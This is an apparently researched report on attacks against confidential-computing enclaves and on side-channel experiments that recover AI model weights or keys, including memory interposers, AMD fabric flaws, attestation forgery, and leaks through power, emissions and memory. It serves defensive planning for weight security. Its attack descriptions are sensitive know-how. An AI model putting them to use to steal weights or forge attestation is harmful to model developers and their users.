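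An interposer attack by Chuang and colleagues affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. AMD's newest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops a hostile hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop an interposer, which reads the data on its way to the memory module. The researchers extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, even though the library's signing code was written to resist timing attacks.

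The researchers extracted the provisioning certification key from a fully updated Intel machine that had Intel's highest trust status. Intel certifies this key, and the machine uses it to certify the keys that sign its attestation reports. With the key, they could sign false SGX or TDX reports for any computer.

Forged processor reports also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract any key from a GPU. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The customer relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to confirm that that GPU is doing the work. The processor's report is the customer's evidence that this software is genuine. The researchers forged the processor's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's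 check while running without any enclave.

A key service that relied on the same two reports could send the key for a model's weights to an unprotected machine. The thief would also need a copy of the encrypted weights. Guards at the developer's datacentre would not prevent the theft of an attestation key, because the thief could extract one by opening any machine with a suitable processor, including a machine they bought themselves.

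Better protection for attestation keys would not be enough either. In another test, Chuang and colleagues took a secret key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to get the network's master key. They did not try to extract the key to a model's weights.

### DDRop

DDR5 made Battering RAM's redirection trick impractical, so for a time attackers could observe the newer memory but not interfere with it. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google showed in *DDRop* (2026) that attackers could interfere with DDR5 too. The researchers say DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

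In the DDRop attack, the attacker makes one short visit to install a DDR5 interposer, which costs less than $200, and does everything else in software. The software steps require control of the hypervisor or operating system, and of the firmware that starts the machine. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but DDRop works with the memory at full speed.

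The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads and decrypts the old data as if they were current. On TDX, the researchers used this against the page tables of a confidential virtual machine. Intel's TDX module clears each new page of these tables before using it. If the device drops that write, the module treats the page's old contents, which the attacker has prepared, as valid entries. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in server memory, much as the Rowhammer attacks on page tables gave access to a GPU's memory.

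Only in TDX's default mode did the researchers show that they could read another virtual machine's private memory and switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy its memory as plaintext. The attacker can scramble the debug setting but not choose its value, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Afterwards the attacker restores the original data, and the victim's attestation shows nothing wrong. On a model server, the copied memory could include the key to the weights, or the weights themselves during loading.

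Cryptographic integrity mode should block both results, because it detects data written under another virtual machine's key. But it doesn't stop attackers from rewriting the records of a virtual machine they started themselves, because those records are encrypted under that machine's own key. One of these records is the launch measurement, which identifies the software the machine started with. The researchers replaced their machine's launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement, so a virtual machine with a backdoor could pass as an approved one.

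This remaining attack is serious for model weights. The stronger mode would protect a virtual machine already running the model, but a key service that trusted the measurement would send the decryption key to the attacker's virtual machine.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | October 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
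| Enclaves | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Access | Physical access to a server | Physical access and privileged software | Physical access and control of the kernel | One short visit, and control of the host's software and firmware |
| Rough cost | Under $1,000 | $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $200 |
| Guarantee that failed | Confidentiality | Integrity and freshness | Confidentiality | Freshness, and through it integrity |
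| Main result | Stole an attestation key | Corrupted or replayed encrypted memory | Stole an attestation key and passed NVIDIA's check without protection | Read a victim's memory (default mode); forged a launch measurement (both modes) |

The prices do not include the researchers' time, but the DDRop team has published its designs and code, so later attackers will not have to repeat most of that work.

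All four attacks target Intel or AMD processors, which NVIDIA's Rubin system does not use.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel both treated the 2025 attacks as out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its notice on Battering RAM, says that AMD plans no mitigation because the attack is outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. Four weeks later, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the same about TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope.

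The researchers reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machines. Schneier, a security writer, also argues that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address.

Intel's own documents give the researchers some support. According to the 2026 paper, TDX protects virtual machines from the "cloud administrator". Johnson and colleagues wrote that most cloud hosts would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", which a host cannot honestly say if it can read their data by opening the server case.

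Still, Intel published the limits of its enclaves, and companies that build services on enclaves while ignoring those limits share some of the blame. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid attestation report join from any location. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* also criticizes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies that use the technology.

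Distinguishing between the operator's software and its technicians does little to help a developer who wants to protect weights from the operator, because a dishonest operator controls both. NVIDIA promises protection against basic DDR interposers, but its confidential mode depends on processors whose makers exclude such attacks from their own promises. Buyers should plan around the processor makers' weaker promise. Current Intel and AMD servers also fall short of the physical resistance that RAND requires at SL4.

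When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. That is only mildly reassuring, because a passive interposer changes nothing in memory and a DDRop attacker can restore whatever they changed.

### Proving who looks after a machine

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption of current processors. A full fix therefore needs new hardware, and nobody has yet shown how to provide the old guarantees for a terabyte of memory at an acceptable speed. The MgX accelerator's method of avoiding the tree would not work here, because ordinary server programs are less predictable than neural networks. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

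Most of the current proposals instead try to show that a trustworthy party holds the machine. Attestation identifies the chip and its software but not the building they are in, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) pointed out before the four attacks. Each Intel, AMD and Arm processor has a unique identifier, so an organization can sign a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. A key service can then refuse to release keys to processors without such a statement.

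| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company, with a signing key from AMD | SEV-SNP only, and intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization the customer trusts | Trusts that organization's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The datacentre operator | Also depends on a separate security module |
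| Proof of Cloud | Several organizations with a joint register | Slow and costly to add machines |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, sets out Intel's format for these endorsements. According to *Mind the Gap*, Data Center Execution Assurance combines evidence from the chipmaker and the datacentre operator. Sakurai reports that the security module in that design takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence, while TEE Anchor adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. Neither delay matters much for a model server that requests its key only when it starts.

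These checks should work well against TEE.fail when the thief has stolen the attestation key from a machine elsewhere. Intel's certificate ties the key to that machine's processor, which is not on the approved list, so the key service rejects even a flawless forgery.

DDRop is harder to stop, because its false report comes from an approved machine in an approved building. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines. An attacker could also steal a server's attestation key before delivery and wait for the buyer to add it to the list. Sakurai suggests that the buyer reset this part of the machine's identity when it arrives.

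### Weights on rented machines and on the developer's own

In a rented datacentre, the cloud company's staff already control the hypervisor and firmware, so someone with a DDRop device needs only a few minutes at the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention the risks of contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments compelling access. A developer who rents TDX or SEV-SNP machines still has to trust the cloud company to control physical access to them.

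Renting an enclave is still safer than renting an ordinary machine. Neither a remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor nor an administrator who never goes near the servers can carry out any of these four attacks without help inside the building. On an ordinary machine, either could read the weights from server memory.

Developers who rent servers can also ask for cryptographic integrity mode. It would block DDRop's attack on a running virtual machine, and Intel says it gives better protection against Rowhammer in server memory. Its tags take up space that ECC would otherwise use, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable, so a cloud company may be reluctant to turn the mode on.

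A developer with its own datacentre doesn't need protection from an outside operator. It also knows which processors it bought, so its key service can keep a list of them and reject attestation keys stolen from any others, without relying on a cloud company's certificate. The remaining physical risks come from the developer's own staff, contractors and suppliers.

An enclave still limits which of these people can steal weights from server memory. TEE.fail and DDRop require both installing an interposer and controlling the host's software, so neither an administrator without access to the racks nor a technician without control of that software can carry them out alone. A state could meet both requirements by recruiting one of each.

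## Software attacks on enclaves and flaws in attestation

An attacker who controls a server's software may not need physical access to the machine. In 2026 researchers published a series of attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that require control of the hypervisor and, in some cases, also of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. A cloud company's administrators and any intruder who takes over their accounts have this control.

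### Four attacks on AMD's internal network

A modern server processor consists of several chips in one package. AMD connects them with the Infinity Fabric, an internal network that carries reads and writes between the cores, the memory controllers, attached devices and the security processor. The security processor sets up SEV-SNP, manages the confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports.

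*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, attributes the weakness to an old assumption that the BIOS and the hypervisor can be trusted. The owner of an ordinary server does trust them, so AMD let them configure the fabric. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but they can still change some of the fabric's settings. If they do, the security processor's reads and writes may end up in the wrong place without causing an error.

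Fabricked, an attack the Zurich group disclosed in April 2026, makes AMD's Infinity Fabric drop the security processor's writes while SEV-SNP starts up. Those writes should fill in the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Without them, the hypervisor can read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

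*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) redirected the writes instead of dropping them. Only the security processor may configure certain parts of the chip, such as the memory controller and the IOMMU. The attack makes it apply settings chosen by the hypervisor. The researchers switched off the IOMMU's protection of a confidential virtual machine, so any device with direct access to memory could read the machine's data. They also forged an attestation report and switched a victim virtual machine into debug mode.

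The third attack, *Staleus* (2026), by Schlüter and Shinde, breaks freshness. Processor cores keep recent data in their caches, so the copy in main memory may be out of date. The security processor normally gets the newest copy, but a hypervisor could change a setting to make it read main memory directly and use old data. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the record that holds a virtual machine's attestation data and debug setting. Their attack needs only software, whereas De Meulemeester and colleagues needed an interposer to make a processor accept stale data.

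The Mior attack followed in November. It redirects the security processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled graphics card. The researchers think the security processor reads values back to check them, and the card can return the expected values. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that start-up finished without errors while part of the real ownership table stayed blank. The team then turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine and read and wrote its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on in both tests and stopped neither attack.

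Like Fabricked, Mior requires control of both the BIOS and the hypervisor. It also requires a device on the PCIe connection, and a GPU server already has several.

| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Shown on | Result | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | Integrity, then confidentiality | Zen 5 | Read and changed memory; forged attestation | November–December 2025 |
| BreakFAST (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) | Integrity and confidentiality | Zen 4, Zen 5 | Forged attestation; turned on debug mode | November–December 2025 |
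| Staleus (CVE-2025-54509) | Freshness, then integrity and confidentiality | Zen 4, Zen 5 | Read and changed memory | November–December 2025 |
| Mior | Integrity, then confidentiality | Zen 5 | Read and changed memory; forged attestation | August 2026, with more due in December |
| SKYFALL (CVE-2026-40671) | Confidentiality | EPYC server processors | Read registers and a disk-encryption key | August 2026, with more due in November |

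(Zen 3, 4 and 5 are successive generations of AMD's processor cores, and EPYC is its server range. CVE numbers are public identifiers for security flaws.)

As with DDRop, a thief could copy the model weights or their key from memory, or use forged attestation to get the key from the key service.

In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD rates the severity of Staleus at 4.0 out of 10 and says a practical attack requires precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that the attack worked every time. AMD's scores for Staleus and Fabricked (5.9) count only a loss of integrity, although both attacks let the attacker read protected memory. An operator who installs fixes in order of severity could leave these two until late, which would be a mistake on a machine that holds valuable weights.

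More attacks of this kind will probably follow. The Zurich group's overview named two, and the group has since published two more. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), also compromised the ownership table, on every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP. According to the overview, the fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components and interact in too many ways for anyone to test them all.

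### SKYFALL and the key in the registers

SKYFALL, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data without changing any. To save time, an AMD core predicts where in its cache it will find the data a program has requested. It bases the prediction on a short hash of the address, and different addresses can have the same hash. The core checks the full address afterwards, but by then it may have briefly used the wrong data, which affects the timing of later instructions.

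*SKYFALL* reports that AMD's processors also compute these hashes for memory that programs cannot normally reach. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can therefore choose an address whose hash matches that of secret data. The attack exposed the saved state of confidential virtual machines, AMD's decrypted microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor) and the memory of the processor's most privileged operating mode.

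The attack builds on flaws AMD disclosed in July 2025 and exploits gaps in the fixes. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, The Hacker News reports, but they had modified the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to advance the victim one step at a time until the key appeared.

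A model server also loads a key into its registers when it decrypts the weights. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so a leak far too slow to copy a terabyte of weights could still reveal it. The thief would then need only the encrypted file, which may be much less guarded.

### Memory errors, logic errors and leaks

Memory-safe hardware would not have stopped any of these five attacks. The four on the fabric exploit logic errors that let hostile software change a setting that should have been locked. The security processor addressed its writes to its own memory, but the fabric sent them elsewhere, so a capability check at the security processor would have allowed them. SKYFALL is a microarchitectural leak, which exposes data through the processor's internal shortcuts, and pointer bounds do not prevent it.

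Enclave firmware also contains memory errors. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022) reported an out-of-bounds read that leaked private data and an out-of-bounds write in the code that verifies RSA signatures in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review*. They also found weak uses of cryptography and logic errors, such as a virtual machine that revealed its launch secrets after deactivation. They worked for Google, which reviewed the firmware with access that most customers do not get.

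| Kind of flaw | Examples on AMD processors | Would memory-safe hardware help? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | The out-of-bounds read and write in Google's review | Probably, if the security processor had it |
| Logic error | Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus, Mior | No |
| Microarchitectural leak | SKYFALL | No |

More recent audits have also found both memory errors and logic errors. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed a buffer overflow in the security processor's start-up code on its desktop and laptop chips, which might let an attacker run code there. A notice on its server processors from the same month, AMD (2026), lists a logic error with a severity of 8.7 that leaves a debug interface with inadequate access control.

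*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) showed that a malicious host could shift a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, which holds the address of a program's working data. The attack is harder to classify because the victim misuses its own memory, much as it would after a memory error, but the cause is a flaw in the processor rather than a bug in the program. Capabilities might limit the damage if the shifted pointer left its bounds, but they would not help if it landed elsewhere in the same stack.

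We can't tell from these examples what share of all enclave flaws are memory errors, because the Zurich group was looking for faults in the fabric. The examples do show that attackers could still steal the weights from an enclave with perfectly memory-safe firmware. The security processor may still be a good place to introduce capabilities, since it is a small controller, like the one CHERI chip on sale.

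### Intel and NVIDIA

Intel also checks that its internal network is correctly configured, but the method is proprietary and undocumented, and the Zurich group found it infeasible to analyse. So the attacks on AMD's fabric don't show that Intel's TDX is safer. *BreakFAST* leaves open whether similar flaws exist on Intel and Arm processors. Staleus does not apply to them, because they do not rely on a separate security processor in the same way.

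Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical software flaws in TDX among the more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November. Some fixes for that batch were still pending or unavailable. The total covers many products, including AMD's graphics software, so it is a poor basis for comparing the two companies' enclaves.

Gu and colleagues studied NVIDIA's GPU enclave and found no way to reach the weights, but they could not examine everything because of closed code. On a server with AMD processors, even a flawless GPU enclave would not protect the weights from Mior, because the virtual machine holds them before the GPU does.

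### Refusing an unpatched machine

Firmware updates can fix BreakFAST and Staleus, and AMD accepted both as within SEV-SNP's threat model, which it had not done for the interposer attacks. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST on 26 September 2025, and AMD sent the first fix to server makers two months later. AMD fixed Fabricked and Staleus in the same round of updates. Details of the three attacks became public between April and June 2026, so a careful operator had months to prepare.

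A dishonest operator, however, would rather keep the flaw. The model's developer therefore needs evidence that the machine has the update, and attestation can supply it. For the newest of the affected server processors, the EPYC 9005 series, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) sets the minimum SEV-SNP firmware version at 5. The check then works as follows:

1. The developer adds this minimum to the key service's policy.
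2. The security processor includes its firmware version in the attestation report and signs the report.
3. If the report gives version 4, the key service refuses to release the key, even though the signature is genuine and the virtual machine is running the approved software.

AMD's chips derive the report's signing key partly from the firmware version. Old firmware does not have the key for a newer version, so the operator cannot pass it off as newer just by writing a higher version number into the report.

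This works only if the attestation report reflects the fix. AMD's notice on Staleus gives no minimum version to check. On AMD's fourth- and fifth-generation servers, the same firmware packages fixed Staleus and Fabricked. A policy that excludes machines vulnerable to Fabricked therefore probably excludes those vulnerable to Staleus, but AMD does not promise this. A 2025 flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode raised a similar problem. AMD fixed it with new microcode, but according to MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*, a server maker's list of security notices, some machines also needed new SEV firmware to support attestation.

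Fixes can also arrive late. AMD lists firmware for Mior from August 2026, but it planned to send server makers a further update in December, a month after the attack became public. Server makers then have to turn AMD's package into a BIOS update for each server model, and the operator has to install it and restart the machine. The Mior researchers have released their code.

Developers who rent servers control only part of this process. They can raise the minimum version on the day AMD publishes it, but they then lose the use of every machine that the cloud company has not yet updated. If a service needs 1,000 servers and the cloud company has updated 600, the developer must run at 60% of capacity or keep sending keys to machines with a known flaw. A deadline for updates in the rental contract would help.

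Cloud customers have to apply some fixes themselves. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) describes leaks between processes inside one virtual machine on the EPYC 9005 series. Customers had to update their own operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines, which on a model server means loading the weights again.

Revocation protects against a chip whose signing key has leaked. The chipmaker puts the chip's certificate on a public list, and a verifier that consults the list rejects everything signed with that key, whatever firmware version the chip reports. But the chipmaker must first find out about the leak, and a passive interposer leaves no trace in memory. Revocation is therefore useful after a published attack or a discovered theft, but much less useful against a thief who keeps the theft secret.

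### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail when the report is accurate. Before sending a secret, a client must confirm what software is running and that the machine at the other end of the connection is the one it checked. *Attested TLS* is meant to establish both. It extends TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, by having the server supply evidence from its enclave as part of the connection. A cryptographic link, called a binding, ties the evidence to that connection.

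Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led an analysis of seven such bindings. None of them prevented a diversion attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). In this attack, the client verifies a legitimate server but unknowingly encrypts its data for a compromised machine.

SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than the server's location. Many machines can run the same approved program, and a client that checks only the program will accept any of them. A better binding cannot fix this because the client never specified which machine it wanted, which is probably why all seven failed.

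Suppose a developer's key service will send the decryption key for the model weights to any enclave running the approved serving program. An attacker has compromised a machine in another country that supports such enclaves, for example by extracting its attestation keys, and redirects the key service's connection to it. The attestation evidence describes the right program and carries a valid signature, so the key service sends the decryption key to the attacker.

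The lists of approved processors and signed ownership statements proposed in response to interposer attacks would also help here by ruling out the machine abroad, but they would not rule out a compromised machine on the list.

The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a high severity rating and affects two products in use. Meta's Private Processing handles WhatsApp users' data in enclaves, where the immediate risk is to messages rather than weights. Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, runs customers' own software in confidential containers, so it could hold a model.

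A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, is adding formal verification to its work on attested connections. Formal verification proves mathematically that a protocol has a stated property under stated assumptions. It should catch diversion if the group includes the server's identity among the properties to prove. Customers would still have to trust the chipmaker, which is one reason Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, questions whether confidential computing can give European customers real independence from foreign suppliers.

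### The signatures themselves

All of these checks are reliable only if nobody can forge a signature without the key. In late 2026 AI developers announced that their models had found new weaknesses in cryptography, but nothing they have made public breaks the signatures that attestation uses.

Google DeepMind's results concern RSA signatures with old, short 1024-bit keys, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys, which use different mathematics. AMD uses RSA higher up its certificate chain, but with 4096-bit keys.

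Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed less. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), they said that they had restricted access to their findings and that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the weaknesses concern elliptic-curve signatures. If one did, replacing the signatures would probably take much longer than an ordinary firmware update, because part of the chain of trust is built into chips already in service.

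## Side-channel experiments that recover model secrets

An attacker who cannot get inside an enclave may still learn something by watching it from outside. A side channel is a leak through the by-products of a computation, such as its timing, power use, radio emissions or memory traffic. SKYFALL used one to recover an encryption key from an AMD processor. Other researchers have tried to recover the model itself, and their targets differ greatly in value:

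- **The architecture** is the number, type and size of a model's layers. It saves a rival some design work, and many attacks on weights require it, but a model cannot run on its architecture alone.
- **Some of the weights** do not make a working model either, although a thief who has the early layers needs less data to train the rest.
- **A working copy** is a full set of weights that performs about as well as the original, even if the individual numbers differ.

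Broadly, the larger the model in these experiments, the less the researchers recovered.

### Neighbours on a shared server

Cloud companies often rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that using separate GPUs does not fully isolate these customers, because the GPUs can share a controller for the server's memory. A customer on one GPU can detect when a language model on another is busy by timing reads of its own data.

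The researchers tried this on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual lengths. If a model's refusals were shorter than its other answers, they could also tell whether it had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. They did not recover any weights.

The attack works only if the model keeps sending data to server memory, which may happen when part of the model runs outside the GPU. A production setup that sent data in bursts leaked too little to be useful. Even in the favourable case, the full attack failed on about a third of new runs.

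Architecture is easier to recover. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) inferred the design of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, from the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's tools give to ordinary users. It identified a model's family with more than 89% accuracy on average, and its numbers of layers and attention heads with 100% accuracy. The largest model tested had about 3 billion parameters. The researchers had trained their classifier on recordings of the same models, so the results show that an attacker can recognise a known design, but not that an attacker can work out a new one.

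Even when an NVIDIA GPU is divided among several customers, power readings may cover the whole chip. In a test on an A100, *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found that a program confined to a slice with 10 of the card's 80 gigabytes of memory could read the power use of the entire GPU.

Links between GPUs also leak information. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) identified with about 97.8% accuracy which of 18 applications, some of them deep-learning models, was using a shared NVLink connection. They tested P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, so the result may not hold for Hopper or Blackwell.

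A hidden program that can already read the weights could use such a link as a *covert channel*, by creating delays that an accomplice on another GPU measures. The NVLink channel carried about 70,600 bits a second, with an error rate of 4.78%. At that speed, sending one terabyte would take 3.6 years. The channel's rate is more than five times the limit in RAND's example of a cap on outgoing data, and a cap that monitors only the network would not count data sent this way. Song and colleagues' channel carries 20 bits a second, so it would take about 12,700 years to send a terabyte but only 13 seconds to send a 256-bit key.

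### Measurements beside the chip

Researchers have mostly needed to open the device to recover weights from a GPU's emissions. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) attacked NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. On one board, the attack recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network that has millions. On a newer board, it recovered 316 from the first layer.

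The attacker also had to know the architecture, have an identical board to practise on, and record the device processing up to 20 million known inputs. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the tensor cores that large language models rely on. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 measurements instead of millions.

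They also measured a desktop GPU running a one-billion-parameter language model, from a metre away and through glass. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and had to pick the eighth from 5,106 candidates. In three attempts, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. This shows that weights leak at a distance, but the researchers say exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

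*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extracting hyperparameters, the settings that define a network's architecture, from Google's Edge TPU. This chip is a small accelerator for devices, so the result is weak evidence about whether the TPUs in Google's datacentres also leak.

### Why deeper layers are harder

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) asked whether such attacks could recover a whole trained model. The team includes three of the five people behind BarraCUDA. They simulated the measurements, which let them start with a perfect attacker whose measurements contain no noise.

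| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free measurements needed for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

By comparison, the same kind of attack recovers a key for AES, a standard cipher, with fewer than ten measurements. For models, the number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights seemed to matter little.

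Rounding is one reason some weights are hard to recover. A chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, and the attacker tests guesses by predicting that total. In the 16-bit format studied, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. If the total is 8, adding 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker cannot tell which weight was used. Another reason is that a trained network discards information from layer to layer, so its deep layers receive less varied data and the attacker has fewer ways to tell one guess from another.

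Some of these effects also help the thief, because rounding removes many small errors before they spread. An approximate copy therefore needs far fewer measurements than an exact one.

With realistic noise and 12.24 million simulated measurements of a trained network, the attack recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second's. When the weights were random and the attacker was given the correct earlier values, as in the BarraCUDA experiments, the attack recovered about 86% and 76%. BarraCUDA's results therefore probably overstate what an attacker could recover from a product's trained network.

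Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026) write in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* that an attack called NNLeak extracted full models from an accelerator. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack on an edge device that recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth. Both accounts can be right if the models NNLeak extracted were small or simple.

### Memory and PCIe traffic

*Hermes Attack* (2020) rebuilt whole models from PCIe traffic on three NVIDIA GPUs, with the same accuracy as the originals. The attackers could read the traffic, so they did not have to infer the weights from faint signals. NVIDIA's confidential mode now encrypts this link, which blocks the attack on servers that use it. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference still runs without that protection.

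In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) exploited the deterministic encryption in AMD's enclaves, which produces patterns of repeated ciphertext. From these patterns they generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data. The generated weights did the same job as the originals but did not reproduce their values. The attacker did not need to know the network's structure. AMD's ciphertext hiding should now block this attack from the hypervisor, though not from an interposer.

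An enclave can also leak secrets through the order in which it uses memory. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked a small network with 11 inputs inside an Intel SGX enclave. They had no physical access, but they controlled the operating system and could track which pages of memory the enclave used. Common mathematical functions in the network run different code for different inputs, so the order of pages depended on the inputs. The researchers recovered every weight in the first layer with an average error below 1%, and some weights in deeper layers.

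Language models use similar functions, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically studied transformer-specific leaks inside enclaves. HyperTheft and the SGX attack both target computation on the CPU, whereas large models do most of their computing on GPUs.

| Study | Target reached | Model attacked | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | None of the three | Language models, up to 14 billion parameters | Another GPU in the same server | Answer length and refusals |
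| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Architecture | Transformers, up to about 3 billion parameters | User account that can read GPU power and temperature | Over 89% accuracy for family, 100% for layers and heads |
| *BarraCUDA* | Some weights | Image network with millions of parameters | Opened device | 9,564 parameters |
| *Kraken* | Some weights | Two-layer image network | Opened device | 288 weights |
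| Spielman and colleagues | Some weights | Network with 11 inputs | Control of the operating system | All first-layer weights, under 1% average error |
| Yuan and colleagues | Working copy | Networks in an AMD enclave | View of encrypted memory | 77–97% test accuracy |
| *Hermes Attack* | Working copy | Networks on three NVIDIA GPUs | Unencrypted PCIe link | Same accuracy as the original |

### A trillion weights at ten an hour

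BarraCUDA's analysis took six minutes for each 16-bit weight, not counting the time to prepare the measurements. At that rate, one computer would need about 11 million years to recover a model with a trillion weights. The work divides easily among computers, but a million of them would still need about 11 years.

This figure is only a rough guide. Better methods could lower it, as *Kraken* did by cutting the number of measurements. But the rate comes from the first two layers of a small network, and deeper layers are much harder to recover. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 96 layers, and Qaiss and colleagues think their techniques are unlikely to scale to such models. The hardware that runs large models is also harder to measure. The GPU on the older Jetson board has one core, while the chip design behind NVIDIA's A100 has 128, and a trillion-parameter model needs several GPUs.

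A developer who fine-tunes a public model is more exposed. With a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves the public weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so a thief needs to recover only the additional weights. At BarraCUDA's rate, recovering 10 million weights would take a million hours, or about six weeks on 1,000 computers. The attack would still have to work on a language model, where attackers can't freely choose the numbers that enter the first layer. They could in *Kraken*'s experiments on image networks.

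### Countermeasures and their costs

Capabilities do not stop these leaks because the attacker breaks no memory rule. Song and colleagues' attacker reads only its own buffer, so every bounds check passes. A person measuring emissions does not need to run a program on the machine. Memory encryption protects data outside the chip, but the cores must multiply plaintext weights, and their power use depends on the values. Encryption also leaves the timing and size of transfers visible.

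The simplest defence against other tenants is not to share the hardware. The largest models already fill whole servers, so this costs their developers little, but a developer who needs one GPU would have to pay for all eight in a typical server. Song and colleagues found a cheaper option in putting tenants on separate memory controllers. This reduced the delay the attacker could measure from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one, but it gives the cloud company less freedom to fill its machines.

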